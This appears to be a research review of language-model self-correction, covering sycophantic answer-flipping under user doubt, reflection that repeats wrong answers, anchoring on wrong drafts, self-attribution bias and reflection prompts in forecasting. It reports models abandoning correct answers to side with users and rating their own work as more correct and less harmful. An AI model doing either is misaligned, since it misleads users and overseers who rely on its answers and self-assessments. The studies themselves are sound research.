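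The simulated answers are also only a rough stand-in for real mistakes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reprints the experiment with the same models and turning points, so it is not a second test.

### Doubt from a user

Unlike an instruction to find faults, the question "Are you sure?" seems to come from someone who may disagree. A model might change its answer because it has detected a mistake, because it treats the question as evidence of one, or because it defers to the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to side with users at the expense of accuracy. They trace it partly to training on human ratings, since raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

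In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that challenges such as "Are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite this figure and show how much a model's reply depends on what else the user writes. In small open-weight models, adding "I think the answer is" and a specific answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since a bare challenge gives the model no particular answer to adopt, so a test in which the user proposes an answer measures something different from a test of "Are you sure?"

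Newer models vary widely in how they respond to such prompts. *Certainty robustness* compares two challenges on 200 maths and reasoning questions. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 67, changing 72 correct answers to wrong ones and six wrong answers to correct ones. After "You are wrong!", it fell only to 114. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132 after the question, but fell to 49 after the contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 to 174 after the question and to 166 after the contradiction. Deference to the user does not explain all of these results, since it should make the contradiction more damaging than the question for every model, and for GPT-5.2 the contradiction was much less damaging.

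None of these figures show what would have happened if the user had simply asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026) added that control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and paired each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation that left the challenge out. The control matters because some answers change even without pushback, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on as many as 26% of its answers to longer arithmetic problems.

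On 240 moral judgments, the models that changed their answers most when a user stated the opposite opinion differed from those that did so when a user merely questioned the answer, and the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. These judgments have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems to distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to the user.

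When a user confidently stated the opposite answer to an arithmetic problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones. It seems to have rechecked its work. Only 15% of its replies in the control condition included written calculations, but 70–91% did under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 dropped correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, and most of its changes came without visible calculation. Measuring only how often each model changed its answer would miss this difference.

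The effect of a challenge also depends on how long the model's reply can be. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged Qwen3-4B with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum length of its reply. With a limit of 96 tokens, accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it rose by 5.7 points. The longer limit raised the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones from 8% to 14%, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 12% to 43%.

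I would not attribute that gain to the challenge, because the first answer was a single letter with no reasoning. The long reply was the model's first chance to work through the question, so a request to explain its reasoning might have helped just as much. Lee also tried using a system prompt to tell the model not to change its answer without a reason, but this made no measurable difference when replies were short.

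Other small models did much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model gave up 42% and 43% of their correct answers under several kinds of pushback, and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. "Are you sure?" hurt the Qwen model more than appeals to authority did, while the Llama model was most vulnerable to emotional appeals.

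These rates do not apply directly to a system in which a model reviews its own work without a user, because a model that gives way too easily to users may still trust its own draft too much. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment that placed a false claim either in a model's own reasoning or in text labelled as coming from elsewhere. On maths problems, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted the claim 83.3% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but only 3.3% of the time when it appeared under a user or tool label. The 3.3% rate was no higher than when the claim had not been planted. The paper attributes this to training that mostly rewards models for responding to other people's messages, and seldom for challenging their own reasoning.

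### The case for fair prompts

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues accept that leading prompts lower accuracy, but deny that this shows models can't correct themselves. They argue that a review can work like step-by-step reasoning, by giving the model more relevant text to draw on before it gives its final answer. They say a fair test needs a temperature of zero and a neutral prompt.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model would approve its first answer with probability $\alpha$ and reject it otherwise. At temperature $T$, the probability of approval becomes

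$$\frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T}+(1-\alpha)^{1/T}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 80%, the model rejects its answer 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 6% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it stops rejecting the answer. Lowering the temperature therefore removes harmful flips that happen by chance, but a model that leans towards rejecting a correct answer will end up rejecting it every time.

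Temperature can't explain all of the earlier results either. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero. One of their prompts was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", which doesn't seem to suggest a mistake. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on CommonSenseQA still fell from 84% to 81.5% after one round, and Llama-2's fell from 64% to 24%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

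Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues would reply that this prompt isn't fair, because the word "correct" can itself influence the model. They compared three sets of prompts at zero temperature. The first asked for problems, the second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided all such words. These are the average accuracies over their benchmarks:

| Model | First answers | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neither |
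|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

The third set improved all four averages, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. This is good evidence that much of the damage in the 2023 experiments came from the prompts, but weaker evidence of a useful ability. For example, GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, from 75.92% to 76.00%, is one extra correct answer out of 1,221.

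The extra computation could also improve accuracy more if used differently. On GSM8K, the fair review raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% with three model calls. Huang and colleagues had raised an earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5% on the same benchmark, also with three calls, by sampling three answers and choosing the most common one.

The two sides therefore agree about leading prompts but still dispute how well models can judge their own answers without the hint. A neutral prompt can protect accuracy by making the model change fewer answers, which requires no skill at finding mistakes. It doesn't always do so, however, and the balanced prompt slightly lowered Llama-3's score on GSM8K. With the same kind of prompt on MMLU, Llama-3 changed only 1.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it also left about 92% of its wrong answers uncorrected.

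## Reflection that repeats the first answer

A reflection prompt can produce a convincing review even when it leaves nine in ten wrong answers unchanged. The model may write out several checks, conclude that its reasoning is sound and repeat its answer. Repeating the answer is a failure only when the answer is wrong, so a low rate of change isn't a fault in itself.

### Three reasons a wrong answer survives

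The model may be unable to find the error. Li divides error-finding into detection (predicting whether a solution is correct) and localisation (identifying the first wrong step). Or the model may find the error but be unable to repair it, perhaps because it lacks a fact or method it needs. Or it may be capable of both, but its first answer biases it towards giving the same answer again.

The reviews can look identical in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to change the model's input and see whether more wrong answers become correct.

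| Change | What a large improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| Point out the wrong step | The model could repair the error but had not found it |
| Delete the first answer and ask again | The first answer was pulling the second towards it |
| Present the same answer as someone else's | The model could find and repair the error but did not do so in its own text |

If the model still fails after learning which step is wrong, and a fresh attempt fails too, it probably can't solve the problem.

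*The Self-Correction Illusion* treats finding the error as the main obstacle to self-correction. It cites a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, in which models could fix an error once they knew where it was but could not reliably find it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata gave newer models the same test, which asks for the first wrong step in a worked solution. GPT-4 found it in 44% of multistep arithmetic problems and 35% of word-sorting problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it in 91% and 64%, so finding the error is still an obstacle, but a smaller one.

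When models look for an error in their own solutions, they can also pick a step that comes after it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the tested models tended to pick a later step in their own solutions than three frontier models did. A revision that starts from the later step keeps the original mistake.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

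Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep reasoning without being asked to review it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this extra reasoning achieves. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five maths benchmarks. A separate language model read each problem and trace and marked every line that stated a possible final answer. A rule-based program checked which of these candidates were correct, so the language model did not have to solve the problem. People reviewed 426 of the marked candidates and agreed with 94%.

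The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a correct one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised final accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

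The 2% figure understates how well the models correct errors, because it includes reflections on answers that were already correct. A more informative measure is how often the candidate after a wrong one is correct. For two small models that Kang and colleagues trained on reasoning traces, this happened only about 4% to 6% of the time. But a model may go through several candidates before it stops. When the researchers made another model, Qwen3-8B, stop at its first candidate, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the program that detected candidates always stopped the model in the right place, the later reasoning had been correcting about a fifth of the errors in first candidates, after subtracting any new errors it introduced.

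Training on examples of successful correction didn't make models better at correcting wrong answers. Kang and colleagues built five training sets from the same problems, varying the share of solutions that included a correction from none to all, and the resulting models were about equally likely to correct a wrong candidate answer. Training on traces with more reflections raised accuracy by about four points, but 3.75 of those came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

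### Reviews with nothing in them

A model can also ignore a request for a review. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US school maths competition. They asked each model to critique every step of its solution and conclude "right" or "wrong". They counted a critique as informative if it at least tried to judge whether the earlier solution was correct. The 7-billion-parameter model never did this, and the 32-billion-parameter model did it 8.5% of the time. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 57.1% to 58.7% for the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the larger one. Because the models so rarely tried to judge their solutions, these results don't show that they were unable to find their errors.

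*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) includes a pilot study that tested two models of about 70 billion parameters with three methods. The first method was plain step-by-step reasoning, and the second alternated reasoning with actions. The third added a five-point checklist to the second. Every three steps, the model had to check its progress, consistency, assumptions and direction, then decide whether to continue. Each model used each method on ten problems from each of six domains (competition maths, logic, household planning, finance, scientific papers and software repair), for a total of 360 runs.

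Huang examined 100 of the Qwen model's reflections and found that 90 were stock statements that everything was on track. Llama mostly ignored the required format. Across 120 checklist runs, reflection changed only one answer, which was wrong both before and after the change.

The checklist never scored best outright on any measure that Huang reports by domain. In competition maths, both models scored zero with it, while with plain reasoning Qwen solved one problem out of ten and Llama solved two. These samples are too small to rank the methods, but repetitive loops explain some of the checklist's harm. After reaching an answer, a model repeatedly generated text questioning whether it was correct and restating it, until it ran out of space. Such loops appeared in 7% of Qwen's checklist runs and 23% of Llama's.

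### When the model knows that it failed

A model doesn't need to detect its own error if someone tells it that its answer has failed. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, did this with a task that has many possible answers. They asked eight models to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

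In each of 64 sessions, a model supplied four questions. Three language models graded them, and a question failed if any grader found that it broke a rule, such as the ban on copying from existing tests. The original model then had to explain each failure, write advice for itself and try again.

| Task | Valid at first | Valid after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Invent new questions | 17.2% | 28.1% |
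| Find and adapt existing trick questions | 28.9% | 60.2% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% |

The researchers never sent valid questions back for revision, so the harm rate was zero by design. The overall gain implies a recovery rate of about 27%. Much of the gain came from having another try. Asking for replacements without written advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice tested. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did better overall, but its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

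When the second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way as the first in 85.4% of cases. Chance alone would have produced a match in 74.7% of cases, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The graders also agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Still, the difference of nearly 11 points is evidence that the explanations often didn't change what the model did next.

In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it must not copy from the test, then proposed a riddle about lily pads that is in the test. After reflecting, it proposed the same riddle again. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the test's questions when asked, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the mistake.

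### The pull of a wrong draft

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an earlier answer makes the next one worse. Eleven reasoning models attempted the same problems with and without a wrong draft, which they were told to verify before writing a new solution. On 13 hard problems from AIME 2025, the draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 81.7%, and on some other problem sets the strongest models lost no accuracy.

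A model's failure to notice that the draft is wrong can't fully explain why it does worse. When the researchers repeated the test, they labeled the draft as incorrect and warned the model not to copy it, but accuracy still fell on most benchmarks.

Cheng and colleagues also examined the structure of the new solutions, using a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how similar they are. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. The researchers compare this to anchoring in people.

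Wrong drafts influenced some models more than others. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged a draft to be wrong, its next solution was still much less accurate than a fresh attempt. In the same situation, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered most of the lost accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft. These results somewhat overstate the models' performance because they exclude every case in which the models misjudged the draft.

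Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch after rejecting a draft. On ten AIME 2024 problems, its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% with no draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts, which is a serious drawback for a model whose first answers are mostly right.

### The same error under two names

The drafts in that experiment came from a small group of open-weight models, so most of the models were reading someone else's work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who seems to have made the error. The same wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui defines the model's blind spot as

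$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, measured as the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than in a user's message. A model with this average blind spot that reached the right answer after 80% of the errors in a user's message would do so after only 28% of those in its own reply. A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the errors are identical.

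However, these models only had to continue their own text, without being asked to review it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this difference to training data, since ordinary training examples seldom show a writer making and correcting a mistake. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

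Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They clearly had the knowledge to correct those errors, but the rest may have been beyond their ability, so presenting a model's work as someone else's is unlikely to fix most of its real mistakes.

Apparent authorship affects ratings as well as corrections. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated identical work as more correct and less harmful when it appeared to be their own. The effect seemed stronger for poor work, and giving the models more room to reason did not remove it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pride and Prejudice* that repeated self-refinement made text from six older models more fluent but also increased the models' bias towards their own output. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced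 the bias.

### Why planted errors are easier to repair

Some experiments have found impressive self-correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and let the original model continue. In one problem, the altered text gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B corrected this to the 1.2 given in the problem and recalculated. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% of the problems with inserted errors, down from 96.4% without them. Llama fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the two smallest models fell to about 10%.

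Von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine reasoning models at five points in their reasoning, inserting false facts, wrong steps, random characters and other material. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", though the interruptions could more than triple the length of their reasoning. But the study used only problems that every model had already solved, which helped isolate the effect of an interruption but excluded problems on which a model would make its own mistakes.

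In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic mistake in the reasoning of three smaller versions of R1 and compared the results with errors the models made on their own. On GSM8K, the models gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases with a planted mistake, even though their written reasoning still reached a wrong conclusion. The models seem to have corrected the mistake without saying so. When they reached a wrong conclusion without a planted mistake, only 7% to 11% of their final answers were correct.

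A planted error usually appears in a solution that was correct up to that point, and it often contradicts something in the problem. A natural error comes from the model itself, and whatever produced it may also lead the model to accept it on review. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may have been artificially easy to spot. Recovery from planted errors is therefore good evidence that a model can correct errors of that kind, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often the model will correct its own.

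Training can make explicit critiques more useful. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,730 examples, many of them critiques. The trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.3% before any review, 62.7% after one round and 66.5% after three. Kang and colleagues tried to teach correction and failed, but either of two differences in method could explain the better result in *Double-Checker*. The models that wrote its training critiques were told whether each answer was correct, and the trained model reviewed only a summary of its solution instead of the full reasoning.

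Untrained models can improve too, though the critique may contribute little to the gain. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small models write eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and take a majority vote. On a set of 500 maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 29.4% with a majority vote alone and 58.0% with the full procedure. Without the critiques it scored 55.6%, so they accounted for only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain.

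### What an empty review costs

If a model repeats its first answer, accuracy doesn't change, although a fresh attempt might have done better. The repetition also wastes computation. Kang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 24.5% by stopping it early on problems where further reflection seemed unlikely to help. This lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, so some of the reflection they cut was useful. In Huang's pilot, the checklist added 30% to 60% more text, and a quarter of Llama's checklist runs hit the length limit.

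The other cost is false reassurance. In Huang's later tests, the same two models approved at least 76% of wrong answers when they acted as checkers. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the checker approves every correct answer and 76% of the wrong ones. After approval, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.20\times0.76}\approx 0.84$$

The approval is worth at most four percentage points, but someone who sees a full page of completed checks will probably assume it is worth much more.

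## What critique, premortem and counterfactual prompts do to forecasts

A model reviewing a forecast of 60% has much less to check than one reviewing a maths solution, where it has some chance of finding a wrong step. The question doesn't contain enough information to settle the outcome in advance, and even a forecast based on a sound argument can score badly.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether reflection prompts improve forecasts. Their 100 questions came from ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, and resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year and whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on 15 December than a week earlier. The four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) had no news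 search and relied on what they had learned in training.

The control prompt asked only for a probability in a set format. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed an instruction. These are the results for the reflection prompts and for the two prompts that did the most damage:

| Prompt | What it asks for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Explain how the event came to happen, then how it failed to happen | −0.008 |
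| Metacognition | Consider whether anything was overlooked | −0.005 |
| Self-critique | Explain the reasoning, then look for errors in it | −0.004 |
| Counterfactual | Imagine that a past outcome had been different | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information | +0.030 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five candidate answers, assess them and pick the most promising | +0.033 |

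The changes are estimates from a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between questions and between language models. With 37 prompts, about two would pass the usual significance test by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Only the Bayesian and propose-evaluate-select prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. The researchers seem to have applied the correction twice in the published table, but applying it once doesn't change which prompts differ significantly.

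The counterfactual prompt therefore did no measurable harm. Its estimate and standard error imply a 95% interval from about −0.015 to +0.006. The upper end is roughly how much a well-calibrated forecaster's score would worsen if every forecast were moved up or down at random by eight percentage points. So a large average harm is unlikely, but the study can't exclude a small one. The instruction was also vague enough that a model could satisfy it by changing something irrelevant. A prompt that names a relevant event might have a different effect.

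A prompt can also have large effects on individual questions even when its average effect is small. The differences from the control score had a standard deviation of 0.126 for the counterfactual prompt and 0.092 for a prompt that only repeated the question. Any change in wording moves forecasts, but the counterfactual instruction seems to have moved them somewhat more, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others.

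The researchers also planned a simpler analysis that averages the differences. It makes nearly every prompt look about 0.005 better. The premortem's improvement becomes 0.013, which is significant before the correction (p = 0.019) but not after it (p = 0.089). Three prompts passed the corrected test, but none of them is a request for a review. Two are questions about how often similar events happen, and the third is a request for a general principle that could guide the forecast.

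The self-critique prompt should be compared with a prompt that also asks for reasoning, because the control asks for neither reasoning nor a review. The chain-of-thought prompt, another of the 37, asks for step-by-step reasoning without a review, and it improved the Brier score by 0.011. The self-critique prompt scored 0.007 worse than the chain-of-thought prompt. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the critique itself helped.

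### Why two prompts did harm

Some prompts may make forecasts less accurate by leading the model to give more extreme numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian prompt may do harm because the model copies the form of the procedure without doing the underlying calculation. Asking for more considerations may also lead the model to invent details and then treat them as evidence.

The published data can test the first of these. Write a forecast as $p = 0.5 + d$, so that $d$ is its distance from 50%, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the event happens and $-1$ if it doesn't. The Brier score is then

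$$\text{BS} = 0.25 + \overline{d^2} - \overline{ds}$$

where the bars denote averages over all forecasts. The term $\overline{d^2}$ is the price of boldness, which a forecaster pays whatever happens. The term $\overline{ds}$ is the reward for leaning towards the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% pays 0.04 for boldness, then gains 0.2 if the event happens or loses 0.2 if it doesn't.

Schoenegger and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts under each prompt, from which we can calculate the penalty for boldness. We can then calculate the reward from the change in the average Brier score. The table shows each prompt relative to the control and uses simple averages because the formula applies to them directly. The figures are approximate because the models refused to answer a few questions.

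| Prompt | Price of boldness | Reward for leaning the right way | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.027 | +0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |
| Chain of thought | +0.017 | +0.033 | −0.016 |
| Self-critique | +0.018 | +0.027 | −0.009 |
| Counterfactual | +0.010 | +0.019 | −0.009 |
| Premortem | +0.003 | +0.016 | −0.013 |

The Bayesian prompt worsened the score entirely by making forecasts bolder, meaning further from 50%, without making them lean much more towards what happened. With propose-evaluate-select, boldness accounts for about half of the loss, and the rest comes from forecasts leaning less towards what happened. Boldness can't fully explain the losses, because chain of thought made forecasts slightly bolder than propose-evaluate-select did and still improved the score. The self-critique and counterfactual prompts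 also made forecasts bolder, but those forecasts leaned towards what happened often enough to offset the harm.

It is less clear why the Bayesian prompt made models too bold. The base-rate-first prompt also has the model start from historical frequencies and then adjust for the case at hand, and it improved the score by 0.011. The Bayesian prompt adds an update for each new piece of information, although these models had no new information. Suppose a model starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and doubles the odds for each of three supporting facts. It ends at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the three facts are really one fact in different words, it should have doubled the odds only once, ending at 33%.

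Double counting of this kind would produce the pattern in the table, but so would updating on invented facts. Brier scores can't distinguish the two, so someone would have to read the responses and check which facts were false and which were repeats.

For propose-evaluate-select, the researchers suggest that models struggle to propose and assess competing predictions in a single response. The instruction to select may also be a poor fit for probabilities. If a model's five candidates are 20%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 90%, picking the most promising one discards the reasoning behind the other four, while averaging them to get 48% uses all five.

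### Longer prompts and a first forecast

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions and added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the instructions that had looked best in the first study. Others came from earlier forecasting papers or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools.

None of the 18 prompts significantly improved forecasts in the main analysis. The best result, −0.009, came from combining a premortem with base rates, pros and cons, and alternative scenarios. A shorter prompt combining the premortem and scenario instructions scored +0.004. The researchers had chosen these instructions because they did well on the same questions. That should have favoured the combinations, which makes the lack of a clear gain more discouraging.

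One prompt, written by expert human forecasters for an earlier study, significantly worsened forecasts, raising the Brier score by 0.023. With this prompt, the model estimates the odds of an event, lists two or three related statements that would make the event more or less likely if they were true, estimates the odds again assuming each statement is true, and combines everything into one forecast. In the simpler analysis, the increase was 0.016 and was not significant after correction.

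The design of this prompt may explain some of the loss. If $A$ is the event and $B$ a related statement, then

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

The prompt has the model estimate $P(A \mid B)$, but not the chance that $B$ is true or the chance of $A$ if $B$ is false. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if a ceasefire holds and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and the ceasefire has a 20% chance of holding. The right forecast is 30%, but a model that has just written down 70% may end up well above 30%. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the models' averages over all the prompts ran from about 42% to 45%, so this kind of upward bias is plausible. The switch from percentages to odds could also have hurt accuracy, and the study didn't test the two changes separately.

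The second study also included a prompt with the same structure as FiveThirtyNine's sanity check, in which the model reviews an initial probability before giving a final one. The change from the control was +0.004, which is not significant.

This prompt comes closest to testing whether a model anchors on an earlier forecast, but the study scores only the final number, so the results don't show how far it moved from the first or whether it should have moved further. Most of the other prompts don't ask for a first number. Even the prompt written to counter anchoring was used without an earlier forecast. It made forecasts more cautious, reducing their average distance from 50% from 13 points to 12, and left the Brier score almost unchanged. A real test would give the same model different first forecasts and measure how much its final forecasts differ.

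All six models date from 2024 and had little forecasting skill without news. In the first study, their average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The researchers found much the same pattern after adding the reasoning models, but the forecasting systems that now match superforecasters are far more accurate and so could lose more accuracy. The results are a good reason to test a reflection prompt on a current model, but they are a poor guide to how large its effect would be.

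### When reflection makes a model say yes more often

Nemkova and Indukuri asked language models to predict whether deaths over the next fortnight would exceed 130% of their recent level in 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine. For each case, the model received 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and predictions from two machine-learning models. Violence escalated in 65 of the cases.

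The researchers compared several ways for Llama-3.3-70B to reconsider its forecast. In generic reflection, the model answered five questions about the evidence, such as how recent it was and what the best counter-argument would be, then either kept its forecast or compared the evidence again. In typed routing, the model also had to name its main source of uncertainty, and a fixed rule chose the next instruction based on its answer. For example, the model was told to compare the evidence source by source if it named conflicting sources, and to discount the weakest signals if it named unreliable data. None of these steps gave the model new evidence.

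Their main measure was F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual escalations that the model predicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{Y+E}$$

where $C$ is the number of escalations the model correctly predicts, $Y$ is the number of times it says yes, and $E$ is the number of actual escalations. The baseline, a single forecast without reflection, scored 0.278. Generic reflection scored 0.296 and typed routing 0.379.

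Nemkova and Indukuri don't compare these scores with those of a forecaster who says yes every time. That forecaster would predict all 65 escalations and say yes 310 times, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 65}{310+65} \approx 0.347$$

This beats both the baseline and generic reflection without using any evidence. A model can therefore raise its F1 by answering yes more often, without getting better at telling yes cases from no cases.

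The published recall and F1 figures show how often each method said yes. The baseline's recall of 38.5% means that it caught 25 escalations, so it must have said yes about $2 \times 25/0.278 - 65 \approx 115$ times. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Method | Times it said yes | Escalations caught | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 115 | 25 | 22% | 0.278 |
| Generic reflection | 158 | 33 | 21% | 0.296 |
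| Routing at random | 160 | 38 | 24% | 0.338 |
| Typed routing | 167 | 44 | 26% | 0.379 |
| Always yes | 310 | 65 | 21% | 0.347 |

Generic reflection added about 43 yes predictions and caught eight more escalations. Choosing 43 cases at random would have caught nine. Accuracy fell from about 58% to 49% because most of the extra yes predictions were false alarms. An aid agency might accept more false alarms to catch more escalations if missing one is much worse than preparing for one that never comes, but it could get the same result by lowering the threshold for a yes.

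The effect is clearer with GPT-4o. Without reflection, it predicted escalation about six times and was right once, for an F1 of 0.028. Generic reflection raised the F1 to 0.272, mainly because the model predicted escalation more often, about 104 times. Of those predictions, 22% were right, barely better than picking cases at random, since 21% of all cases were escalations. None of the methods tested with GPT-4o beat the F1 from predicting escalation in every case.

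Typed routing did somewhat better than this. Llama's 167 yes predictions included 44 escalations, nine more than random picks would include on average. But the experiment doesn't establish that diagnosing the type of uncertainty mattered. When the researchers assigned the type at random, F1 was still 0.338, not significantly different from typed routing. The gain over the baseline was 0.101, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.185. On 300 cases from 12 other countries, typed routing scored 0.280 and generic reflection 0.290, neither significantly better than the baseline's 0.260.

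For Ukraine, generic reflection lowered F1 from 0.167 to 0.091, while typed routing raised it to 0.500. Nemkova and Indukuri attribute the fall to hedging. Across all five countries, generic reflection cut the model's confidence by 0.232 on escalations it had correctly predicted, and by nearly as much where it had correctly predicted none. Typed routing cut confidence by only 0.043 on the correctly predicted escalations. A couple of cases can change the Ukrainian F1 scores a lot, since each country had only 13 escalations on average.

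The researchers converted each model's stated confidence into a probability using a curve fitted to other cases from the same set. All six versions of the procedure then had Brier scores of 0.165 or 0.166, the same as answering 21% every time. The confidence figures therefore carried almost no information about which conflicts would escalate, and no form of reflection added any.

### Forecasts written as fiction

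Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, extended the premortem's imagined hindsight by asking for the whole forecast as a film script. In the script, set the day after the event might have happened, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether it did and recall the probability their own forecasting models gave it. Lu compared this prompt with a direct request for a forecast, using 12 language models and 334 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Both prompts included the same news summaries.

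The script made 11 of the 12 models less accurate. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.135 to 0.199, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.180 to 0.269, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Only Qwen3-235B improved, from 0.192 to 0.187. Lu also tested 130 other questions, collecting the news as each one opened, and 10 of the 12 models did worse with the script. Some of the losses were smaller on these questions, and o3's score rose only from 0.138 to 0.154.

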